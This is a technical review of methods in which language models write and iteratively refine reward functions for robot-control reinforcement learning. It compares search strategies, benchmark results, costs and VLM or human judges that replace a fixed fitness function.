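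CARD (Sun and colleagues, 2025) writes only one reward function per round. Before training on it, CARD uses the function to score trajectories stored from earlier rounds, and skips the training if the successful trajectories don't score above the failed ones. Suppose a function rewards a gripper at every step for being near a drawer handle. A stored failure that hovered by the handle for the whole episode could then score higher than a success that opened the drawer and moved on, and CARD would reject the function using almost no compute. The check works only if there are some stored successes, and it covers only behaviour that earlier policies have shown, so a new policy can still find a loophole that no stored trajectory contains.

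### One step of a tree search

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the reward functions in a tree and searches it with Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go. Each node holds a reward function, a short statement of its design idea, its fitness score and its training record. A node's children are revisions of its reward function. Weak reward functions stay in the tree, so the search can return to them.

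A step begins at the root. At each level the search moves to the child $c$ of the current node $p$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(c) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda \left( \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (N(p)+1)}{N(c)}} + v(c) \right)$$

until it reaches a node without children. $Q(c)$ reflects the fitness of $c$ and its descendants, and $N(c)$ counts visits. The square root is large for nodes that the search has rarely tried. The last term, $v(c)$, comes from asking the language model how closely the reward matches the way an expert would do the task, which helps early on, when most fitness scores are near zero. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to 0, so the search explores at first and later concentrates on what has worked.

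Here is one step with invented numbers. A search with a budget of 80 candidates has two programs, A and B, below the root. It has already expanded A, which therefore has eight children and a visit count of 8. A's own policy succeeded 30% of the time and that of its best child 50%. The search replaces a parent's $Q$ with 30% of its old value plus 70% of its best child's, so $Q(A) = 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.44$. B has no children, a visit count of 1 and a success rate of 20%. Suppose that $Q$ ranges from 0 to 0.5 and that $v$ is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B:

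| Program | Normalised $Q$ | Square root | Total now ($\lambda = 0.36$) | Total near the end ($\lambda = 0.04$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.40 | 2.15 | 1.39 | 0.51 |

The search picks B, though near the end of the budget it would have picked A. The language model writes eight revisions of B. Two add or remove components, two change only the numbers, and two combine B with high-scoring programs from elsewhere in the tree. For the seventh, the model reviews B's ancestors and works out which changes helped. The eighth must differ in structure from programs already in the tree. PPO trains a policy on each revision. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, $Q(B)$ rises to $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, slightly above $Q(A)$. B's visit count becomes 8, and the next step begins at the root.

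### Crossover, and refitting the weights

Gao and colleagues show the code before and after a crossover on a task in which one hand throws an object and the other catches it. Let $d$ be the object's distance from its goal, $l$ and $r$ its distances from the left and right hands, and $h$ the distance between the hands. The parent reward function has five components: closeness to the goal, a bonus of 1 when $d$ is below 0.1, a penalty of $|l - r|$, a term between 0 and 1 for having both hands near the object, and a penalty of $0.01h$.

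The crossover prompt contains the parent, some high-scoring programs and their training records, with an instruction to write a program that combines components that worked well. The resulting program keeps the goal term and the $|l-r|$ penalty and doubles the bonus. It replaces the limited hand term with $-0.5(l + r)$, which still rewards moving the hands closer when they are far from the object. It also replaces $-0.01h$, which had little effect, with $e^{-h}$. Moving the hands from 20 to 30 cm apart used to lower the reward by 0.001 and now lowers it by about 0.08.

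The doubtful $|l-r|$ penalty remained unchanged. It is largest when the object is in one hand and far from the other, which is how a catch normally ends. The policy can reduce the penalty by bringing the hands together, and the $e^{-h}$ term now rewards it for doing so.

R* (Li and colleagues, 2025) does its crossover without a language model. For a quarter of each batch, a script inserts a component from one archived reward function into another. This costs no tokens, but the inserted component may be on a quite different scale from the rest, so R* also refits the numbers. The language model writes small programs, called critics, that compare two stretches of a trajectory and pick the better one. R* then adjusts the reward's parameters so that its totals agree with the critics. The Bradley–Terry model, on which this fit rests, turns two totals into the probability that the first stretch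 is better:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_2 - R_1}}$$

Suppose a reward has a reaching component and a lifting component, both with weight 1. In one stretch the robot collects 8 points for reaching and 1 for lifting. In another it collects 10 for reaching and never lifts the object. The critic ranks the first stretch higher, but the totals are 9 and 10, which gives that ranking a probability of only 0.27. Raising the lifting weight to 4 changes the totals to 12 and 10, and the probability rises to 0.88. R* can make this adjustment without training a policy, but the quality of the new weights depends on the critics.

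### A separate tool for the numbers

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (URDP), let the language model choose the components of the reward function but not their weights. They argue that language models choose components well but tune weights badly. They report that results got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac tasks with Eureka and 1% with URDP. These percentages presumably count repeated runs or rounds, since there are only nine Isaac tasks. In three quarters of the Eureka cases, the model had changed only the weights, and on one task it kept alternating between the same few settings.

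URDP samples several reward functions from the language model and gives each component an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the share of samples that contain nearly the same component. A distance term that appears in 14 of 16 samples gets 0.125, and a term that appears in only one gets 0.94. Before training, URDP discards samples that only repeat the components of another sample. It sets the component weights in the remaining samples by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far and their fitness scores, then tries the weights with the largest predicted improvement. The uncertainty scores limit how far this search moves the weights of unusual components from the best values found so far.

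It isn't clear how much tuning the unusual components get. According to the text, samples with high uncertainty get more tuning steps, but the pseudocode divides the number of steps by the uncertainty, so they get fewer.

Yang and colleagues report that URDP needed about 40 trainings per Isaac task to reach its best result, compared with 69 for Eureka. On the two-handed tasks, the figures were 58 and 80. With equal numbers of trainings, policies trained on URDP's rewards succeeded 68% of the time on the two-handed tasks, compared with 47% for Eureka's. In another test, they kept the two stages separate but had the language model tune the weights. It did worse than Bayesian optimisation, which supports their view that language models are weak at this kind of tuning.

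### Roles for the language model

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best reward functions found so far and gives the language model three roles. As explorer, the model looks at two of the five and tries something different. As guardian, it makes cautious changes to the best one, such as rescaling or smoothing a component. As evolver, it combines the best one with another of the five and adds small variations.

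The first round of 16 candidates uses no roles. Over the next four rounds, the explorer writes 12, 8, 4 and then 0 of the candidates, while the guardian and the evolver each write 2, 4, 6 and then 8. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the explorer's rewards had an average fitness of 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the guardian's and 17.7 for the evolver's. The explorer can still be useful despite its low average. On a pot-lifting task, every first-round reward scored zero, and the explorer then found one that worked, which the other two roles improved.

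Chang and colleagues also varied how many rewards R2E keeps. On the running-ant task, keeping 16 instead of five lowered the final score from 7.26 to 3.84, which they attribute to weaker parents. But in another of their experiments, the best of a single round of 16 candidates scored 4.83. A search that runs four more rounds and always keeps its best reward should score at least that high. Much of the drop is therefore probably due to chance, and smaller differences in the same experiment also warrant some caution.

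### What the groups' own comparisons show

Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues each gave every method 80 candidates per IsaacGym task. These are the average human-normalised scores, on the scale where training on $F$ directly gives 0 and the human reward 1:

| Method | Gao and colleagues (GPT-4o, 7 tasks) | Chang and colleagues (Qwen3-Max, 6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.46 |
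| REvolve | 2.03 | 1.85 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| R2E | – | 2.49 |

The new method wins in both studies, but both results depend heavily on the cabinet task, where the normalised score is as unstable as it was in Eureka's own results. RF-Agent's policy opened the cabinet 79% of the time, compared with 11% for the policy trained on the human-written reward, which gives a normalised score of nearly 11. The published figures imply that this task accounts for about four fifths of RF-Agent's lead over Eureka and of R2E's lead. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score at 3. With that cap, RF-Agent would average about 1.58 and Eureka about 1.45.

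Other evidence also favours RF-Agent. Its lead was larger with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, 1.70 to 0.63, and remains substantial without the cabinet task. On three of the harder two-handed tasks, where each method had 512 candidates, RF-Agent roughly matched the human reward's success rate, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of it. Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen. In one, the ant has to run to a checkpoint and return. It succeeded 82% of the time with RF-Agent's reward, 63% with REvolve's and 52% with Eureka's.

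### One benchmark for six methods

For the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic rewrote 14 published methods as settings files for one shared program. Each file sets choices such as how many candidates the method samples, what feedback the language model receives and how the method picks a winner. Methods that make the same choice run the same code, so accidental differences, such as how two programs break ties, can't affect the comparison.

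The BIRD researchers compared Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. (RDA has a vision-language model judge images of the policy's behaviour and never uses the benchmark's score.) The 21 tasks come from four suites:

- Meta-World MT10, ten tasks in which a robot arm opens, pushes or picks up objects;
- Gym MuJoCo, five standard control tasks such as hopping and swimming;
- Assistax, four tasks in which a robot helps a person, for example with feeding;
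- HumanoidBench, from which they took walking and crawling.

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. A search had five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 policy trainings, and each training ran for one million steps (20 million on Assistax). Within a suite, every method used the same learning algorithm with the same settings. Each method ran ten searches per task on the first two suites and five on the others. CARD had a smaller budget of four policy trainings per search and ran only on the first two suites.

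REvolve performed best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. CARD did worse than the rest, but the gap was smaller than the researchers expected for a method with a tenth of the training.

Equalizing the budgets required changing the methods, so these results don't refute the earlier papers. Eureka, REvolve and R* normally sample 16 candidates per round but were limited to eight. REvolve was also cut from 13 islands to three, and RF-Agent from 11 rounds to five. After its first batch, RF-Agent could expand only four nodes, which gives a tree search few choices. Many tasks were also too easy to separate the methods, since the published methods had reached the ceiling on six of the ten Meta-World tasks. The benchmark does show that with a strong language model and 40 trainings, the choice among these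 methods makes little difference on most of these tasks.

### Thirty design choices, four clear gains

The BIRD researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in the methods to which they applied (Eureka, RDA and CARD). They used nine tasks with five searches for each combination, and divided the change in score by how much the original methods' scores varied on that task. Four choices clearly helped:

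- **Peak own-reward checkpoint.** A policy can get worse late in training. This choice judges each candidate by the saved version of its policy that earned the highest return under the candidate's own reward, instead of by the final version. It doesn't need $F$.
- **Summarised feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the evaluation.
- **Task success as fitness.** The search ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task.
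- **Four-turn history.** The prompt contains the last four turns of the exchange with the language model.

Ranking by task success brings the search closer to what the benchmark measures, so that gain is not surprising. Someone without a task-success score cannot rank this way. If "clearly" means that the 95% interval excludes zero, about one of 30 useless choices would be expected to pass by chance. Any single entry on the list could therefore be due to chance, but the list as a whole is unlikely to be.

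Several ideas behind the methods described above showed no clear benefit. One was continuing from the best reward of the whole search, which should prevent Eureka's problem of building on a worse program. The others included a population of 16, separate islands and writing down a design idea before the code. Feedback on individual reward components didn't clearly help either, although Eureka had done worse without it in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. GPT-4 may have needed the detail more than Claude Opus 5 does, or the tasks may differ. With only nine tasks, a real effect could also go undetected.

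A check like CARD's also brought no benefit in a separate set of experiments. Before training, it tested whether each candidate reward function gave an expert policy more reward than a random one, and it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Such a check saves no training when the language model rarely makes the mistakes that the check can catch.

### The ERA recipes

To test whether simple choices improve results when combined, the BIRD researchers changed RDA step by step, trying 24 configurations on the four Meta-World tasks that still had room for improvement. To save money, most trials used 24 to 30 training runs instead of the full 40. The researchers stopped when a configuration with all 40 runs beat RDA's average success on these tasks by 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

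The resulting method, ERA-U (U for unsupervised), adds five things to RDA. The language model writes down its design idea before the code, and the judge scores on a continuous scale and sees numbers from the simulator as well as images. The search also uses the checkpoint that scores highest on the candidate's own reward, and it replaces its current best reward only when a new one beats it. ERA-S, the supervised version, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own signal instead of the judge's rating. The researchers did no tuning for it.

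ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second among all methods over the 21 tasks. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing every search by one method with every search by another on the same task and giving the win to the higher score. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. ERA-U's lead over REvolve seems too small to be meaningful, because the paper ranks ERA-U second overall but also describes it as better than every supervised method "except REvolve". The order stayed the same when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

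Several things limit the claim that these are better search methods. Elo ratings count wins and ignore margins, so a lead of 0.01 is worth as much as one of 0.5. ERA-S also receives the visual judge's feedback, which Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* do not. Like RDA, both recipes start each new policy from the best one found so far, while the other methods train from scratch. By the fifth round an ERA policy can have up to five million steps behind it, and a Eureka policy has one million. The budget is equal in the number of trainings but not in how long the winning policy has trained. (This warm start was among the 30 choices and didn't clearly help by itself.)

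The researchers tuned no other method this way, and they used only one language model to write rewards. They reasonably present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can improve results, and they expect further search to produce better recipes. When people rated the behaviour of the trained policies, those with high scores did not always behave as people wanted. The benchmark covers only robot control, but the loop has been useful elsewhere. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) applied it to routing data between satellites, and the policy trained with its best reward delivered data at a rate within about 3% of one trained with an expert-designed reward.

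### What a search costs

Training dominates the cost. For BIRD's main experiments, the published totals work out as follows:

| Suite | Searches | Total computing time | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 800 | 4,200 hours on 8 virtual CPUs | about 5 hours |
| Gym MuJoCo | 400 | 1,400 hours on 8 virtual CPUs | 3.5 hours |
| Assistax | 214 | 1,600 hours on an H200 graphics card | 7.5 hours |
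| HumanoidBench | 93 | 2,200 hours on an H200 graphics card | about 24 hours |

The roughly 1,500 searches used about 200,000 language model calls and 2.2 billion tokens. That is nearly 1.5 million tokens per search, or about 37,000 per policy in a search of 40 policies.

The searches by Gao and colleagues used far fewer tokens. On the running-ant task, Eureka used about 137,000 tokens ($0.18) and RF-Agent about 327,000 ($0.32). Most of RF-Agent's extra tokens are in the prompts, which contain older programs and their training records. The 14-cent difference hardly matters compared with the training, which took an average of nine hours per IsaacGym task on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards. The two-handed tasks, with up to 512 candidates each, took 40 hours.

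Using more tokens to avoid training runs is therefore usually worthwhile. URDP and CARD aim directly to reduce the number of training runs. RF-Agent needs as many as Eureka for the same number of candidates, but Gao and colleagues say their next goal is to reduce the number of training runs.

### Does iteration beat plain sampling?

All these methods revise earlier rewards on the assumption that this works better than asking for new ones. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat 32 first attempts, but they did not test 80 first attempts, the number of candidates in a full search. The BIRD researchers ran that test with Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks.

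With 16 candidates, writing them all at once or in several rounds made no visible difference to Eureka's results on seven of the ten tasks. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), writing all 16 at once did worst. With 80 candidates, the advantage of several rounds nearly disappeared. Five rounds that shrank from 40 candidates to five beat a single round of 80 by 0.01 in success rate (interval −0.01 to 0.02). Five rounds that grew from five candidates to 40 beat the single round by 0.02 over all tasks and by 0.06 on the three hardest (interval 0.01 to 0.11 on those three). Feedback between rounds seems to help most when candidates are few and the task is hard. On an easy task, one of 80 first attempts by a strong model will probably be good enough.

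Chang and colleagues give some evidence from harder tasks that more rounds can help more than more candidates per round. On a task in which two hands open a pen's cap, R2E succeeded 75% of the time after five rounds of eight candidates but only 65% after three rounds of 16, even though the three rounds used more candidates in total (48 instead of 40). Five rounds of eight also did better on the ant and hand-turning tasks. However, R2E's roles change from round to round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

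Later rounds may add little because they make only small changes to the reward. Most generated rewards are weighted sums, and the BIRD researchers suggest that revisions mainly adjust the weights, which fits what Yang and colleagues saw in Eureka. The BIRD researchers also used a measure called EPIC to find how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. EPIC removes any potential-based hints, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved do not change the optimal policy, and then converts the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

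On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards were at a distance of about 0.2 from the human-designed reference rewards, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Random rewards were at a distance of 0.65. Over five rounds, the distance rose slightly for every method measured, and rewards closer to the reference did not score better. The first draft was therefore already close to the human design, and later rounds that trained better policies did not do so by moving closer to it.

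A second October 2026 paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), questions the value of iteration for a wider class of programs. It analyses 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Three tasks concern the scheduling or routing of computer workloads and data, two are geometry problems, and none is reward design. A revision used about six times as many tokens as a new attempt, because its prompt contains earlier programs. When both methods were given equal tokens, plain sampling got about six times as many attempts, and evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three it led by 23 to 28%, all on the same geometry problem, where improving a good solution keeps producing gains.

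Counting tokens instead of programs reduced evolution's average advantage over sampling only from 9% to 7%, a smaller change than the title suggests. The advantage fell to about 2% once programs that the scoring code should have rejected were excluded. On one task, for example, evolution appeared to be five times as good as sampling because its best program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Oved and colleagues also note that their comparison stops while evolution is still improving, so it may understate what evolution can do with more tokens.

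Their token budgets do not suit reward design. Six times as many reward functions would need six times as many training runs, and training takes far more compute than generating the tokens. A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of training, as the BIRD experiments nearly do.

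## Choosing rewards without a fitness function

Eureka searches for a reward function that maximises $F$, but it cannot check whether $F$ is worth maximising. A person has to define the goal by writing $F$ before the search starts.

A fitness function $F$ for balancing a pole on a cart takes a few minutes to write. For a racing driver who should win and also show good sportsmanship, writing $F$ may be as hard as writing the reward. Ma and colleagues list this difficulty among Eureka's limitations and give running "in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to specify mathematically.

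This is the main objection to Eureka in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025). Cardenoso and Caarls also point out that in a later release of Eureka, the fitness functions for the running ant and humanoid use an internal simulator variable that doesn't appear in the observation code. To score average forward speed instead, they had to rebuild the calculation from other internal parts of the environment. A user who wants a new $F$ may therefore need to know the simulator's code quite well.

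Researchers have tried four substitutes for the fitness function $F$: a person's comments, metrics that the language model writes, pairwise choices between policies, and a vision-language model's ratings of images.

### A person's comments

Ma and colleagues tested the first substitute on a humanoid learning to run. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16. A person watched the trained policy and typed a comment in plain language, which replaced the automatic reward reflection.

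In one comment, the person giving feedback said the robot now moved like a duck, with alternating legs but a very low torso. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, added a reward for height and set the reward to −1 whenever the torso dropped below a fixed height. Under the next policy, the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation, but dropped the low-torso penalty. The person noticed this in GPT-4's reply and asked for the penalty back, and GPT-4 restored it in the fifth reward function.

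Someone watching the video can see the hopping but has to guess at its cause. The reward function that produced it already had a penalty for feet off the ground. But the code counts the feet off the ground across all the robots training in parallel and subtracts the total from every robot's reward, so the effect of one robot's jump is hard to separate from the effects of the others' jumps. GPT-4 also had to guess at the cause, since it no longer received the record of the reward components.

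Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had not worked on the project, one of this policy and one of the best policy from the ordinary Eureka search. The students' experience with reinforcement learning varied widely. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. The study is good evidence that people prefer this gait, but because all 20 students judged the same two policies, it is weak evidence about how often the method would produce a better one.

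A viewer can judge whether a gait looks stable but can't measure its exact speed or the joint forces. A person can also watch only so many policies. This experiment required watching just one per round, whereas a full Eureka search trains up to 80. The remaining substitutes use a model to do most of the watching.

### Metrics written by the language model

Cardenoso and Caarls built a system called LEARN-Opt, in which the language model writes the evaluation as well as the reward. The user supplies two texts, a description of the system (what each observation and action means, when an episode ends) and the task objective. The system doesn't use the environment's source code. The search then runs as follows:

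1. The language model writes eight reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each.
2. The system runs the policies and stores their states and actions in tables with named columns.
3. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. It then writes one function that computes the metric from a table and another that ranks the candidates by it. Together these form an "analyzer".
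4. The model repeats step 3 until there are three analyzers. Each votes for a candidate, and the majority wins.
5. The winner's code and metric values go into the prompt for the next round. The same three analyzers judge every later round.

The vote guards against one badly chosen metric. If each analyzer independently picked the right candidate 70% of the time, at least two of the three would pick it 78% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same language model writes all three and may misread the task in the same way each time. Cardenoso and Caarls compared the council's choices with those of human-written metrics on 150 stored sets of candidates. Accuracy improved with more analyzers, though not noticeably beyond three, and it fell when each analyzer used more metrics.

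The main experiment covered five tasks, with ten searches per task for LEARN-Opt and ten for Eureka. Both used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and five rounds of eight candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls scored the final rewards with human-written metrics, which Eureka had used as its $F$ and LEARN-Opt had not seen. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt that selected candidates with the human metrics. Each cell gives the average of the ten searches and then the best of the ten, measured on training runs with new random seeds:

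| Task and metric | Reference reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 / 4.52 | 5.59 / 3.40 | 6.88 / 3.38 |
| Quadcopter: distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.37 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 | 7.01 / 7.49 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 | 4.53 / 5.14 |
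| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.54 |

LEARN-Opt did about as well as Eureka without being given a way to score policies. But on all five tasks, the average search by either method produced a worse reward than the reference. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. Choosing the best result still requires a way to score policies, though, and the table's best-of-ten figures use the human metrics for that.

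The last two columns best show how much a human-written metric helps, since the searches are otherwise the same. On the ant task, the human metric raised the average speed by about a third and cut the standard deviation between searches from 2.50 to 0.41. It also helped a lot on the quadcopter. It made almost no difference on the humanoid and cabinet tasks, and on the pole task the average got worse, though results varied widely between searches.

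The analyzers have exact numbers, so they can measure speed far better than someone watching a video, but they have no access to anything outside the table. If contact force isn't a column, no metric can include it, and a clumsy gait counts against a policy only if the model wrote a metric for it. The five tasks hardly test these limits, because each goal depends on a few columns at most, such as the pole's angle or the quadcopter's distance from its target in three directions. For the pole, the system description even explains that upright means an angle of zero. The experiment shows that a small model can usually find the right columns. Cardenoso and Caarls also claim that LEARN-Opt suits novel or ill-defined tasks, but they have no direct evidence for that.

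### Choosing between racing drivers

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, training drivers for the video game Gran Turismo 7. (The first author is Michel Ma, not the Ma who led Eureka.) The task description was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared these drivers with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver that Sony had trained on a reward function that reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined over time.

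Each search had four rounds. A language model wrote ten reward functions per round, and a filter picked five for training. The filter uses choices between pairs of drivers that the search has stored from earlier rounds. For each stored pair, it checks whether the new reward function gives the preferred driver the higher average reward per step. If the function agrees with $P$ of the $n$ stored choices, its score is

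$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

which is 1 for full agreement, −1 for none and 0 for half. A function that agrees with eight choices out of ten scores 0.6.

After training, the system compares every pair of the five drivers, ten pairs in all. It takes the first lap or the first three minutes of each race, whichever is shorter, and cuts it into 15-second clips. A VLM gets one clip of each driver side by side, together with the game's data for every frame, and describes the differences. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must name the better driver, with no ties allowed. The system ranks the five drivers to pick a winner, and one of the researchers watches the winner drive and writes a comment. The comment, the winning reward function and its training record go into the next prompt.

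Ma, Subramanian and colleagues checked the choices against those of ten people who knew the game. The people judged from video alone:

| Judge | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with game data and video | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. With both inputs, the model came close to the level at which people agree with each other, but most of that came from the data. Adding video to the data raised the score by less than 3 points, while adding data to the video raised it by 11. It would therefore be misleading to describe this model's judging as "a VLM watches the race." The model was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and newer models may well be better at video.

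The filter contributed little. In a later test, it needed about 100 stored choices before its scores predicted the judge's preferences comfortably better than chance. A search collected ten choices per round, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last.

### From pairwise choices to a ranking

The system turns the ten choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, the same model that R* uses to refit reward weights. It gives each driver $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that

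$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

The fitted strengths are those that make the observed choices most likely. At that point, each driver's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Here is an invented round with five drivers:

| Driver | Preferred over | Wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | C, E | 2 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | A, B | 2 | 1 |
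| E | D | 1 | 0.4 |

The choices contradict each other, since A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. The model treats such loops as noise. With these strengths, A should beat B, C or D 71% of the time (2.5/3.5) and E 86% of the time (2.5/2.9). That gives 3 × 0.71 + 0.86, or about 3 expected wins, which matches the number observed. A has the highest strength, so it wins overall even though it lost to D.

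When every pair meets exactly once, as here, ranking by strength always gives the same order as ranking by number of wins, so counting wins would pick the same driver. The model becomes useful when some pairs are missing, because a win over a strong opponent then counts for more.

The strengths are also relative, so multiplying all five by ten changes none of the probabilities. The ranking shows which of the five drivers is best but not whether any of them is good, whereas an $F$ of 0.1 would show that the whole round had failed. Strengths from separate rounds can be compared only if at least one driver takes part in both.

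### What the human comments added

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two reduced versions. The first, much like Text2Reward, wrote and trained a single reward per round and kept the human comments. The second kept the ten candidates, the filter and the ranking, but used comments from a language model instead of a human. The final drivers started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. A driver was valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers.

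| Version | Valid drivers | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full search, comments by a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between ten and eight could easily be luck, but the drop to three is much harder to explain that way. In 2023, Ma and colleagues suggested that VLMs could watch the policy and write the comments in place of a person, and the third version comes close to testing that idea. It used the same judge to pick winners as the full system, so choosing well between candidates was not enough to guide the search. A few sentences per round from someone who knew what clean racing looks like made most of the difference. But part of the gap may come from the prompt, which told the language model to describe the driving without calling anything good or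 bad.

The judge also worked from incomplete evidence. It received at most three minutes of each video, which ran for 10 to 30 minutes. The drivers in the videos had trained for only a fifth as long as the final drivers, and most had probably not finished learning. Training was shortened to limit the time and hardware needed. A full GT Sophy training takes about ten days on one A100 graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Even with the shorter training, the 20 runs in a search would take about 40 days on the same equipment.

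The system was most useful for tasks that had no score. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked it for one driver that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible, and it needed only one search for each. People judged the results from video, and the researchers say they can't tell how close to optimal the driving is.

### Rating images against subtasks

In *RDA*, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to give each policy an absolute rating instead of comparing it with others. They focus on instructions about how to do a task, such as "with natural motion, walk to the package and push it with both hands". A success rate for moving the package would not measure whether the policy walks naturally or pushes with both hands. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Lee and colleagues observed that such coarse scores produce policies that reach the goal but disregard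 the instruction.

RDA first has the VLM split the instruction into subtasks. Each generated reward is a weighted sum with one component per subtask. After training, the VLM scores images of the policy's behaviour against each subtask, and RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. It then revises the reward code and the list of subtasks, so the definition of success can change during the search.

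Scoring each subtask separately helps the language model identify which component to work on, for example when walking scores well and pushing scores badly. But the average score can be misleading. Suppose the subtasks are walking naturally, reaching the package and pushing it. A policy that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 never moves the package, but it averages 0.60. RDA would keep it over a policy that scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, which averages 0.57.

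The BIRD researchers gave the judge 20 evenly spaced images of an episode. In a 1,000-step episode, that is one image every 50 steps, so a brief slip or knock can fall between two images. Still images also don't show speed or contact force. The researchers suspect that this is why RDA's results were less consistent on the humanoid tasks and the tasks where a robot assists a person. An image shows whether a button is down, but it may not show whether a robot arm is touching a patient's skin, let alone how hard. On such tasks, even people's ratings from video tracked the benchmark score only weakly.

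Numbers from the simulator can fill some of these gaps. ERA-U gives the judge these numbers along with the images, and it ranked above RDA, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The Gran Turismo comparison is more direct evidence, because game data helped the judge far more than video did.

### A fixed score or a judge that can err

Removing $F$ can bring the search closer to what people want, because $F$ is often a crude summary of it. In the humanoid study, most viewers preferred the policy that scored slightly worse on $F$. A sentence was also enough to produce good drifting, although no one had a formula for it.

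A search without $F$ still optimises the judge's opinion, and the judge works from a task description that may be wrong. The description of the DoorCloseInward task, for example, describes the opposite of what $F$ rewards. A method given only the description would train a policy to open the door, and its judge would approve. The BIRD researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions in their own work.

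A judge's mistakes also matter more when success is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge recognises every real success but also passes 5% of failures. If 10% of candidates succeed, about 31% of those the judge passes are failures, and if only 1% succeed, the share rises to 83%. The search then builds its next round on one of the candidates that passed. The effect is general, and it is worst on hard tasks, where help with reward design would be most valuable.

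BIRD's data suggest a second weakness, in judging high-scoring policies. On policies with low benchmark scores, the VLM judge's ratings were about as close to the score as people's were. On high-scoring policies, the judge's average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. Some of that disagreement may come from flaws in the benchmark. If most of it comes from the judge, the ranking gets less reliable as the policies improve, which would limit how good they can become.

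Errors in $F$ are at least easier to look for. $F$ is a few lines of code that anyone can read, and it gives the same policy the same score under the same conditions. A VLM's standard isn't written down anywhere and may shift with the prompt or the camera angle. In the BIRD experiments, the judge rated clips in which the camera hid the relevant part of the scene. People noticed and re-rendered the clips. The researchers therefore advise against using current models' feedback as the only check on a system that improves itself.

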